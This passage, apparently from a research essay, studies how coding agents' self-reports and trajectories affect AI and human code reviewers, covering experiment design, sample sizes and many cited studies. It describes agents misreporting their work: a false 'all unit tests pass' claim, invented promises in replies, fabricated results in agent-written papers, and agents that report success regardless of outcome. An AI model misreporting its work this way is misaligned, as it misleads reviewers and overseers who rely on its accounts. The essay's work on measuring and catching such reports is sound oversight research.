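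Pairing the results for each change makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a reviewer catches 110 of 200 defective changes without the report and 124 of the same 200 with it. If these were two unrelated samples, chance could easily explain the gap between 55% and 62% (p ≈ 0.16). Suppose also that the reviewer catches 104 of the changes both times, so it catches 20 only with the report and 6 only without it. If the report made no difference, those 26 would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

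A model can also give different verdicts on identical input, so each condition needs several runs. The evaluator should average the runs for each change before comparing conditions, because repeated reviews of one change aren't independent data points. Changes made for the same task aren't independent either, so the evaluator should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, kept the runs, the verifier and the question the same and changed only the evidence the verifier could see. They collapsed several operations into one, hid work that the agent had delegated, or cut out the early history. Of the verdicts that had been right with the original record, 31.0%, 30.9% and 20.3% respectively became wrong or disappeared. Restoring the missing record recovered 85.5% of these losses.

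Those rates probably overstate the effect of the evidence. They include only verdicts that were right at first, and some of those were lucky guesses that may flip by chance. They also leave out verdicts that went from wrong to right when the evidence shrank. A test of self-reports should count changes in both directions. It should also count abstentions separately, since a reviewer that declines to judge takes up somebody's time but doesn't let a defect through. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, verifiers that judged directly mostly failed by giving wrong verdicts, while those that first had to assess the evidence more often gave no verdict.

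### Adding one source at a time

A single comparison between "diff" and "diff plus everything the agent wrote" can show that something helped, but not what. A series of conditions that each add one source would be more informative:

| The reviewer has | What the added source tests | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| The request, the diff and the repository | Starting point | The request concerns timeouts, so the reviewer can check that other errors don't trigger a retry |
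| Also an outside summary | Help with reading the diff | Three attempts with increasing delays, in plain words |
| Also the self-report | What the agent's account adds to a good summary | The gateway's limit, the missing credentials and the false claim about unit tests |
| Also all the agent's messages | Plans, doubts and assumptions that the report omits | Possibly a remark about the failing tests |
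| Also the full trajectory | Tool calls and their output | The output that shows 2 of 41 tests failing |

The request belongs in the first row because it isn't part of the agent's account and reviewers judge code better when they have it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both assessed programs less accurately without a description of the problem. Anwar and colleagues similarly define the value of reading a model's chain of thought as a monitor's accuracy with it minus the accuracy of a monitor that has only the prompt.

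As in the substitution test, the outside summary comes before the self-report so that the agent gets no credit for merely making the diff easier to read. The control group can again receive a second outside summary instead of the self-report.

Giving an AI reviewer more material can also make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on pull requests that human engineers had already reviewed. With the diff and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues the engineers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added surrounding code, and worse again when he added details of the tests. Kumar suspects that the extra material diluted the models' attention. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, because the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is usually a little shorter than a word).

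A reviewer with both the report and the trajectory also does not necessarily compare them. Some of Mohammadi's faults were invented promises added to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when the record contained no subscription. The judge that could see every step went through all six, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run. Of four such invented sentences, it flagged one every time and the other three once in 42 attempts. A payment reviewer with the full trajectory could likewise have the failed test output and still accept sentence 5.

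### 339 implementations and their trajectories

Luo and colleagues published the experiment closest to this series in November 2026. They wanted to know whether a coding agent's trajectory helps another model find problems in the agent's code. They first looked for public projects that had both recorded trajectories and human reviews, but found few review comments, so they made their own.

Their method gives a language model the request and two versions of the code, a first version and a better one. The model then writes the comments that a reviewer might have made on the first. To test the method, Luo and colleagues collected 100 pull requests by people, from 49 repositories, with 126 human review comments in total. Each pull request had exactly two commits, the original change and the version that the project merged. In a pull request for Alamofire, a networking library, the original code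 would have tried to load an Apple framework on Linux and Windows. The model identified this problem from the corrected version, and a human reviewer had raised the same point.

Over three rounds, the model recovered an average of 81% of the human comments, and every comment it wrote matched one of them. That is a very good result, but the test was favourable. When a project's second commit responds to a review, the difference between the versions directly indicates what the reviewer disliked.

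For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, each with hidden tests and a reference solution. Three coding models each attempted every task, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with the reference solution and wrote 882 comments as the answer key. *Sphinx* (2026) also generates review comments by comparing a model's code with a known correct version.

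A reference solution is a weaker guide than a merged correction because it is a separate piece of work, and it may differ from the agent's code only because its author preferred another design. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 882 comments may be wrong, duplicated or incomplete. The check against human comments also used a different model, GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all the implementations through two programs, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. With three coding models, this made six configurations. In every condition the reviewer had the diff and the repository. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided whether a review comment matched one in the answer key. If task $i$ has $G_i$ comments in the key and the reviewer finds $C_i$ of them, recall for a configuration is

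$$R = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i G_i}.$$

The key may omit problems that GPT-5.6 Sol can't recognise, because that model wrote it. Any such omissions affect all the conditions, so they matter more for the absolute figures than for the differences between conditions.

Luo and colleagues compared the diff alone with five ways of using the trajectory. The simplest gave the reviewer the whole file. The "messages" condition kept the request and everything the agent wrote, including its closing report, and dropped the tool calls and their output. For the "evidence-linked map", the reviewer read the trajectory before the code and turned it into a list of questions, each tied to the events that prompted it. The important questions also named a place in the code, a case that might break it and a way to check. The table gives the recall for these conditions:

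| Code by | Reviewed in | Diff only | Full trajectory | Messages | Evidence-linked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |
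| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |
| **Mean** | | **23.03%** | **25.87%** | **29.03%** | **30.35%** |

The other two methods did slightly worse than messages. Reviewers that picked out whatever seemed useful in the trajectory before reading the code averaged 27.83%. Those that read the code first, then used the trajectory to challenge their conclusions, averaged 27.08%.

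The full trajectory lowered recall on GPT-5.6 Sol's code in both programs, but only by two comments in one and one in the other, out of 185 in the answer key for that model's code. These results show no benefit rather than harm. The reviewer was also GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have accepted its own assumptions as natural. The key also had about half as many comments on its code as on the other models' code, so the remaining problems may have been harder to find.

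Luo and colleagues repeated all the conditions three times in one configuration, GPT-5.5's code reviewed in Copilot. Recall stayed between 26.20% and 28.45% with the diff alone, and averaged 36.71% with either the messages or the map. In that configuration, the gain over the diff was much larger than the variation between runs, but the map's small advantage over the messages disappeared. The other five configurations had one run each.

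The messages helped more than the full trajectory, even though the trajectory contains them. Reviewers with the trajectory had to open it with a tool, and only about 10% of its text reached them, whereas the messages were short enough to read. The full-trajectory condition therefore tested the effect of having the file available rather than of reading it.

Reviewers with only the diff still found problems that the map's reviewers missed. Across the six configurations, both groups found 288 of the same comments, the map's reviewers alone found 286, and the diff-only reviewers alone found 140. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because two diff-only reviews of the same code would also differ. Without knowing by how much, it is hard to say whether the trajectory distracted the map's reviewers from problems in the code.

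Reviews with the map also cost more, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 each, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone, and took a median of 3 to 7 minutes instead of about 2. A project could run roughly two to four diff-only reviews for the same money and pool their comments, but Luo and colleagues did not test how many problems that would find. On these figures, the messages are better value than the map, at $0.45 to $0.60 per review.

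The map had a bigger advantage on defects that broke the hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra identified 51 comments in the answer key that explained such a failure. Mean recall on these was 22.90% with the diff, 30.81% with the messages and 40.40% with the map. These are the defects a reviewer most needs to catch, but the three coding models average only 17 such comments each, so one comment can move a configuration's recall by about 6 points.

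### Leads for the reviewer

In this study's cattrs case, the agent's false assurance about developers' hooks led the reviewer to the bug. The faulty mode converted the text "1" to the number 1, which looks correct, so a reviewer who wasn't thinking about hooks might well have accepted it.

The assurance helped only because the reviewer tested it. A reviewer that believed it would have had less reason to look at the hooks than one that saw only the diff.

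In another example, the useful lead was a test result. FastAPI is a framework for web services in which developers can place one group of addresses, called a router, inside another. The agent had to add a setting for automatic responses that could be on, off or unspecified. If the inner router's setting was unspecified, it should follow the outer router's. During the run, a test of which setting takes precedence failed. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in its chosen set passed. The map included the question of whether the repair would also hold for nested or reused routers. When the reviewer tried a nested case, it got an error instead of a response. The code had changed "unspecified" to "off" when it copied the inner router, so the outer setting had no effect.

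An outside summary could hardly have provided that lead, because the diff doesn't record that the first attempt failed. The agent could have provided it by writing in its closing report, "The precedence test failed at first, and I have not tried nested routers."

### Did the trajectory help, or the request?

Luo and colleagues gave the diff-only reviewers no description of the task. The other reviewers saw the diff and the agent's trajectory, which begins with the user's request. Some of the gain may therefore come from the request rather than the agent's record of its work.

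The answer key increases this risk because GPT-5.6 Sol had the task description when it wrote the 882 comments. Some of them may therefore concern required behaviour that the agent never implemented, which a reviewer can easily miss without knowing what the user asked for. For cattrs, the diff shows a new way to convert data but may not show everything the user wanted from it.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the maps just restated the request. Of the 4,928 questions in the maps, 98.74% cite events later in the trajectory, and 98.58% cite tool calls or their output, so the maps are unlikely to be paraphrases of the request. But a question can cite a later event and still draw its point from the request, and the citations don't show which questions led to the extra matches. The messages condition has no such citations, so this evidence doesn't apply to it.

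The full-trajectory condition provides a better argument, because its reviewers also had the request, at the beginning of the file, but gained only 2.83 points over the diff. If the request alone accounted for the 6-point gain from the messages, these reviewers should have gained about as much, unless they skipped the beginning or the rest of the file distracted them. Kumar's results make distraction a real possibility. The request may well explain part of the gain from the messages, but probably not all of it.

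The missing condition would give the diff-only reviewers the request. Repeating all six configurations this way would cost only about $300, based on those reviewers' median costs.

Testing the map requires a further control because the reviewers who used it also worked differently. They wrote questions in advance, ran up to ten focused checks, could delegate work to other agents, and made a separate pass through the code. Mohammadi's results show how much instructions alone can change a judge's performance. In a fair comparison, the control reviewers would follow the same procedure but draw their questions from the request and the diff.

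*R2E-Gym* (2025) includes an older comparison that seems to have kept the request in both conditions. Its verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an agent's patch solves a task, was right 68.01% of the time when it saw the patch without the agent's trajectory and 71.82% when it saw both. When the verifier chose among 26 attempts at each problem, adding the trajectory raised the share of problems solved from 37.6% to 42.8%.

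Part of that gain may come from the agent's tone. In one failed attempt that the verifier approved, the text that received the most attention inside the verifier model included the agent's remark "Great! The fix works." Attention is only a rough guide to what drives a model's output. An agent may well sound more confident when it has succeeded, however, and a trained verifier can then raise its accuracy by learning to trust confident wording. Such a verifier will wrongly approve failed work when the agent sounds confident. A further condition could test this by rewriting every report in the same neutral tone while keeping its facts.

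For self-reports, the biggest gap is that no condition separates the closing message from the agent's other messages. The messages condition includes every plan and remark from the run, and the assumption about hooks in cattrs came from the middle of the run. A reviewer with only the request, the diff and the closing message might do as well as one with all the messages, or no better than one with no messages. Luo and colleagues have saved the trajectories, so somebody could test this without running the coding agents again.

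### Counting wrong comments

Another limitation of recall is that a reviewer can raise it by complaining about everything. Luo and colleagues do not report precision because the answer key is incomplete, so a comment that isn't in it may still be right. Omitting precision is reasonable, but it leaves open whether reviewers with more information also made more false complaints.

Across the six configurations, the published counts show that diff-only reviewers made 1,945 comments and found 428 of the comments in the answer key. Reviewers with the messages made 1,890 and found 545, and those with the map made 1,994 and found 574. The higher recall therefore did not come from writing longer lists, though the counts can't show how many of the remaining comments were wrong.

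Song and Zhao (2026), in *CIVER*, test a reviewer's finding by repairing the alleged defect and checking whether the finding goes away. A finding about a genuine defect should disappear after the repair but remain after an unrelated edit. Their system correctly identified 77% of genuine defects in this way. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) instead scores the result of the review. One model writes a program, another reviews it, and the researchers test the final version, counting separately the errors that the review fixed and those it introduced. A wrong comment therefore lowers the score if somebody acts on it.

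The simplest way to cover merge decisions would be to also ask each reviewer to accept or reject the change. DeepSWE's hidden tests already show which implementations fail, so the catch rate and over-rejection rate could be calculated from the reviewers' answers.

### Research papers written by agents

Outside ordinary software work, the closest experiments involve AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The paper is the agent's self-report, and the code and logs show what it did. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw from the agent's paper alone or from the paper, logs and code together. For each kind, the study used 200 cases, half of which had the flaw.

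| Flaw | Caught, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best test results reported | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| **Overall** | **47.0%** | **78.3%** | **44.3%** | **30.0%** |

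Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, roughly chance, to 74.0%. Unlike the code-review experiment, this one measured false alarms, which fell while the catch rate rose. An auditor that simply flagged more projects would have raised both. Even with all the evidence, the auditor still wrongly flagged three in ten clean projects.

Part of the gap is due to how Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah made the cases. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them. To create leaks of test data, they changed the code and altered the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, an auditor with only the paper could not have seen the leak, just as Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not see a skipped eligibility check. For these cases, the result confirms that the evidence was outside the paper, but it can't show how often such flaws go unreported in real papers. Auditors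 also received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 30 pieces of research on the inner workings of language models, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Its AI evaluator worked through a checklist using the report and the code, which it could run, and agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the judgements. Two restricted versions, one with only the report and one that could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45% agreement. Lacking evidence, they mostly erred by failing work that the experts passed. The experts had tried to reproduce the results themselves, so the full evaluator also had the evidence most like theirs.

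A third comparison shows why the reviewer has to stay the same. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers. Average scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower on a 10-point scale when reviewers could inspect the code and logs than when a reviewer had only the manuscript. But one reviewing system gave the manuscript-only scores and three different agents gave the others, and those agents may be harsher. The size of the drop also doesn't closely follow the amount of fabrication. Claude Code's scores fell by 0.85 and Kimi Code's by 0.86, although Zhang and colleagues found mismatches between paper and evidence in 31% of Claude Code's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's.

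All three experiments start with the agent's account and add the evidence. None gives the auditor the logs and code without the paper, so they can't measure what the account itself contributes. The paper might help by stating which result matters and where to look for it, or its polished story might make the auditor more lenient. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's 800 labelled cases would be enough to test this.

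## Testing reports on human reviewers

Unlike an AI reviewer, a person gets tired, may already know the code, and can decide not to review a change. Results from AI reviewers may therefore not carry over to people, and a test on people needs a different design. Research from before coding agents gives a good idea of what human reviewers want from an author.

### What reviewers ask authors

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review code, interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments and surveyed 873 programmers. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small errors of logic. Questions and answers about what the change meant were more common. Reviewers had the most difficulty understanding the change,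 especially the reason for it. The programmers also said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review, so a report that explains the reason for a change might help reviewers catch defects that aren't in the report.

How much a description helps depends on how well the reviewer knows the code. In the interviews, people who owned the changed files often skipped the description and went straight to the code. People who didn't know the files relied on the description and wanted it to cover "what was changed and why". An experiment that recruits only a project's maintainers could show no effect from reports only because hardly anyone read them.

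Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, sorted 900 discussions from three open-source projects, OpenStack, Android and Qt. Each discussion began with a reviewer's question. Apart from a few they discarded, the questions fell into seven kinds, and the first three in this table were the most common:

| What the reviewer needs | Example for the payment change | Is the answer in the diff? |
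|---|---|---|
| Whether an alternative would work | Would a queue be better than retrying? | Partly: the diff doesn't show what the agent tried and dropped |
| Whether they have understood correctly | Do the three attempts include the first call? | Yes, with careful reading |
| The reason for a choice | Why three? | No |
| The surrounding code | What else calls charge()? | No, but it is in the repository |
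| Whether a part is necessary | Does the project already have a retry function? | No, but it is in the repository |
| Special expertise | Who knows the gateway's rules? | No |
| Whether to split the change | Could the delays go in separately? | Mostly |

The median wait for an answer was under seven hours for almost every kind of question, and about 18% of the discussions never got an answer. A report that answers the third question in advance could spare a reviewer that wait.

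Participants in an experiment need the repository as well as the diff, because otherwise the report would get credit for facts that reviewers normally look up. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, and its detection method missed many such references. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested featuring a different function, which was already in a file the agent hadn't touched.

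None of the seven needs is for evidence that the code works, though reviewers of agents' code often ask for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication differs on these pull requests, 60% described asking for tests, logs, benchmarks or other proof, and 38% described having to reconstruct the purpose or context. An agent would meet the demand for proof better by honestly stating which tests it couldn't run than by adding another paragraph about the code.

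### Whether anyone reviews the change

A report can also affect whether a review happens. In the same survey, 56.9% of respondents said they require a clear description or purpose before they start reviewing an AI-written pull request, and 66.5% said they require passing tests. A vague or generic AI-written description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, at 64.9%, ahead of missing tests at 51.0%.

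Passing tests don't remove the demand for an explanation. If a change was meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged and it passed the automated checks, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it without further explanation when a person wrote it, but only 19.7% would when AI generated it. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI code always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat the measured gap as an upper bound.

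These are people's own accounts of what they do. Public records suggest that many agents' changes get little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Humans visibly participated in 15.9%, though maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

To measure how reports affect which changes people choose to review, researchers could give participants more changes than they have time to review and record which ones they skip. An experiment that makes everyone review every change can't measure this effect. If participants review a change first because of a well-written report that contains no useful information, the report has only gained the agent attention.

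### A controlled experiment

The experiment needs both acceptable and defective changes, as a test on AI reviewers does. To get defective changes, it is better to plant the cause of the defect before the run, for example in a library that the agent will use, or to collect changes that the agent got wrong by itself. Breaking good changes after the agent has written its report is easiest, but the report then describes code that no longer exists. A statement such as "All unit tests pass" could become false even though it was true when the agent wrote it.

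Every reviewer gets the request, the diff, the repository and whatever test results the project normally shows. One group, or arm, gets nothing else. A second also gets an outside summary, and a third gets the agent's self-report instead. As in the substitution test, the summary and the self-report should match in length and format, and reviewers shouldn't know who wrote them.

Researchers can randomly assign each person to one arm, or use a crossover, in which each person works in every arm but never sees the same change twice. *AgentGUI* (2026) used a small crossover to test a tool for viewing agents' runs. Eight people each answered questions about two runs, viewing one in the new tool and the other in an existing tool. Half started with the new tool, and each run appeared equally often in both tools, so an easy run couldn't favour either.

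In a crossover, reading a report can affect how someone reviews later changes. Someone who reads "I could not run the integration tests" in one review may start asking about integration tests in the next, even without a report. This would make the arms look more alike than they are. Varying the order distributes this effect across the arms but doesn't remove it. A researcher can check for it by comparing only each person's first few reviews.

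The experiment needs to measure four outcomes. The first is whether reviewers made better decisions, as measured by the catch rate and over-rejection. Second, reviewers should name the defect they found, because a reviewer who rejects broken code over its variable names is right mostly by luck. The third is review time, which matters only alongside accuracy because reviewers can finish fastest by accepting the report without checking it. Fourth, reviewers should rate their confidence in each verdict. An informative report should sometimes lower that confidence. For example, a reviewer who learns that nobody ran the integration tests has good reason to be less sure that the payment client works.

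### How many reviews it takes

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of defective changes without the report and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

independent reviews. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power.

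All 385 reviews must be of defective changes, because the catch rate is calculated only from those. If half the changes are acceptable, each arm needs 770 reviews and the three arms need 2,310. At 20 minutes per review, the three arms would take 770 hours of skilled work.

Reviews by one person aren't independent, since some people reject nearly everything and others hardly anything. If each person stays in one arm and reviews $m$ defective changes, the required number grows by a factor of

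$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's verdicts. With ten defective changes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs 732 such reviews, or 74 people instead of 39.

This correlation helps in a crossover, where each reviewer works in every arm, because a strict reviewer is strict in all of them. With the same correlation, about 347 reviews of defective changes per arm would be enough, provided the report helps everyone about equally and nothing carries over from one review to the next. Hundreds of reviews of the same five bugs would mostly show how reports affect those five bugs, so the set of changes should be large and the analysis should allow for differences between changes as well as between reviewers.

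Comparing the self-report with the outside summary is even harder, because the difference may be as small as the one *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found between models' own explanations and those written by other models. If reviewers caught 55% of defects with the outside summary and 60% with the self-report, an experiment would need about 1,530 reviews of defective changes in each arm. Detecting a fall in over-rejection from 20% to 15% would take about 900 reviews of acceptable changes in each arm.

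### Two studies of real pull requests

Records of real pull requests are plentiful and much easier to collect. In 2023, GitHub tested Copilot for Pull Requests, which let developers type a marker into a description and have a bot replace it with GPT-4's text about the change. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,256 pull requests that contained such text with 54,188 that didn't, nearly all from the same projects. Because the text described a developer's finished change, it was closer to an outside summary than to a self-report.

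Projects merged 84% of the pull requests with Copilot's text and 71% of the others. Xiao and colleagues then reweighted the two groups to make them similar in 17 respects, such as the size of the change and the author's experience. They estimated that the text cut review time by an average of 19.3 hours and multiplied the odds of merging by 1.57 (95% interval 1.35 to 1.84).

The second result, which they describe as a 1.57 times higher likelihood, is an odds ratio. Projects had merged 76% of the finished pull requests in the comparison group, so an odds ratio of 1.57 means a rise to about 83%. A likelihood 1.57 times as high would be more than 100%.

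The average saving of 19.3 hours is in "review time", which here runs from the opening of the pull request to its closing, including nights, weekends and any other time when nobody was looking at it. Half of the comparison group closed within about 16 hours, so the saving must come largely from pull requests that stayed open much longer. The median pull request in each group had no reviewer comments.

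The reweighting is questionable because it adjusts for things that Copilot's text may itself have changed, which can hide part of the text's effect or create a false one. The 17 characteristics include the length of the description, which Copilot's text directly increases (the median was 1,825 characters with it and 343 without), and the numbers of comments and reviewers, which mostly come after the description. The reweighting also could not adjust for the developer's reasons for requesting a summary, which might include having a tidy change that was ready to merge.

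The more useful finding may be what developers added to the generated text by hand. One developer crossed out the generated summary and wrote underneath, "Nope, you didn't get it this time". Of the additions the researchers classified, 22.7% were links to related issues or documents, 12.8% explained the purpose of the change, and 9.2% covered testing. A model that sees only the diff can't reliably supply any of these.

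Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied descriptions that agents wrote for their own pull requests. They measured 11 features of 33,596 pull requests, including the length of the description and its use of headings, lists, emoji and polite phrases, and compared the five agents' styles with what happened next:

| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time to merge or close |
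|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings and lists | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues associate structured descriptions with faster responses and completion. But Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, so the comparison can't separate the effect of structure from the effects of Codex's other traits, including its smaller changes. For questions about style, the sample size is five agents, regardless of how many pull requests each one wrote. Cursor wrote mostly plain text, came second on both measures, and received the highest share of negative comments.

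The time for Codex is also suspiciously short. Half of its finished pull requests closed within about a minute, which is too short to read most changes, let alone test them. The developer who ran the agent may have already looked at the work somewhere else, or may have merged it unread. Either way, the headings didn't help anyone review the code. Watanabe and colleagues say that their data don't support causal claims, and that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

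### Why a merge isn't evidence of learning

Better data on merging wouldn't solve the problem, because a merge rate mixes good decisions with bad ones. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, and compare three invented cases:

| | Merged | Catch rate | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 82% | 50% | 10% |
| Persuasive report | 92% | 20% | 5% |
| Informative report | 80% | 80% | 5% |

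The persuasive report makes reviewers more willing to accept any change. They reject 40 fewer good changes but let through 60 more defective ones, and they probably work faster because they check less. This report scores much better on merge rate and speed. The informative report reduces both kinds of mistakes, but the merge rate falls by two points because reviewers stop more defective changes.

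Randomly hiding reports on a live project would control for differences between agents, developers and changes. To measure outcomes, though, researchers would still need to find out which merged changes were defective, from later tests, repairs or reversals, and which rejected changes were fine. The low acceptance rate that Gong and colleagues found for pull requests with inconsistent descriptions is hard to interpret without the same information.

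### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

A controlled experiment on explanations shows how much confidence and accuracy can differ. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. For each prediction, volunteers saw the follow-up, a related yes/no question and GPT-4's answer to the yes/no question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer.

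Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations always came in the second phase, so some of the increase in confidence may be due to practice or a second look. Measuring how much would have required a group that repeated the task without explanations. Even so, the increase in confidence is large, given that participants were still wrong more than a third of the time.

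In some cases the explanation changed a volunteer's correct prediction to a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would classify police officers' work as dangerous. The inference was sensible, but it didn't match GPT-4's answer. A report that "all unit tests pass" could have the same effect on a reviewer who had been about to run the tests.

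Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to AI judges. Explanations raised a weaker judge's score by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by 15, compared with 2 for people. The judges could decline to guess, which may partly explain the difference, since an explanation could raise their score by making them guess more often. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. This is a good reason not to assume that the gains in Luo and colleagues' code-review experiment would appear with human reviewers.

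The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but only in the AI judges. Without an explanation, a judge often repeated GPT-4's original answer. Explanations usually made this less common. When the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, GPT-4's explanations made judges 20 to 30 points less likely to repeat it. So a text can reduce anchoring as well as cause it, and it is an open question which effect an agent's report has on a human reviewer.

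An experiment could test for anchoring in two ways. It could have some reviewers record a verdict from the diff before they open the report, then compare their final verdicts with those of reviewers who read the report first. It could also vary where the defect is. If reviewers with the report catch more defects in the code it mentions and fewer in the code it doesn't, compared with reviewers without it, the report has mainly shifted their attention. In the payment change, for example, they might check the retry count carefully but miss a double charge.

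### People checking agents' runs

In several experiments from 2026, people checked what an agent had done, mostly on computer and web tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of an agent that operates a computer. The standard display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, but participants using it still missed small errors that had a large impact.

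*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat view of a finished run with a diagram of its workflow. People remembered an average of 94% of the agent's major steps with the diagram, significantly more than with the chat view. But a reviewer can remember a step without noticing that it is wrong. The study also included runs with errors. In one, the agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. In another, it read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old ones before adding more. Some participants inspected only the final output, such as the rows in the spreadsheet, while others compared it with the request or reran a step.

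The second error shows why how reviewers check matters as much as what material they are given. The agent could truthfully report, "I read the existing reviews," and a reviewer who checked the log would find the right tool call. The reviewer would discover the mistake only by comparing the old rows with the new ones.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang (2026) tried to make such comparisons easier with a system that gives people interactive versions of the web pages behind an agent's answer. Someone who notices that the agent searched in the wrong city can correct the city on the page and get the right results. In a controlled study with 14 participants, the system reduced the time they needed and the effort they reported.

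These studies, like *AgentGUI*, compare ways of presenting a run. None of them isolates the self-report by withholding only the agent's own account from one group. Their samples are also small for measuring its effect. Suppose 14 people each reviewed ten defective changes, half with the report and half without. Even if all the reviews were independent, the catch rate would have to rise from 50% to about 72% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A direct test could start from the display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and show one group the steps with the agent's summaries, another the steps with a different model's summaries, and a third only the steps.

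## Testing what agents report when work has gone wrong

A report is most useful when the work has failed and the artifact doesn't show it. But failed runs are usually a minority, so an average over all runs can hide how an agent reports them. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 200 of them defective, an agent that always reports success is correct 80% of the time. If a better model makes only 20 defective changes, always reporting success becomes 98% accurate because the code has improved, but the reviewer still gets no warning about any of the 20.

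### Sorting runs by outcome and report

To measure reporting separately from the quality of the work, an evaluator fixes a success check before the run, such as a hidden test or a database query, and keeps it from the agent. The check decides whether the work succeeded, whatever the agent writes. The evaluator then sorts each run as a success, an admitted failure or an unadmitted failure. With $A$ admitted and $U$ unadmitted failures, the admission rate is

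$$a = \frac{A}{A+U},$$

the share of failures that the agent reports, given that they happened. Runs that end without any report need a separate count.

An agent could reach an admission rate of 100% by ending every report with "this may not work". The evaluator therefore also needs the false-alarm rate $b$, the share of successful runs that the agent reports as failures. If a share $\pi$ of all runs fail, the chance that a run reported as a success has really failed is

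$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{reported as success}) = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)(1-b)}.$$

If 20% of changes are defective, and an agent admits 60% of its failures and raises false alarms on 5% of good changes, then a change it reports as successful has a 9.5% chance of being defective. If the agent always reports success, that chance stays at 20%, so a reviewer learns nothing from the report about whether the change works.

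An admission should count only if it covers what failed. In the payment example, the agent admits that it could not run the integration tests but writes that all the unit tests pass. If the success check is the unit tests, the run is still an unadmitted failure.

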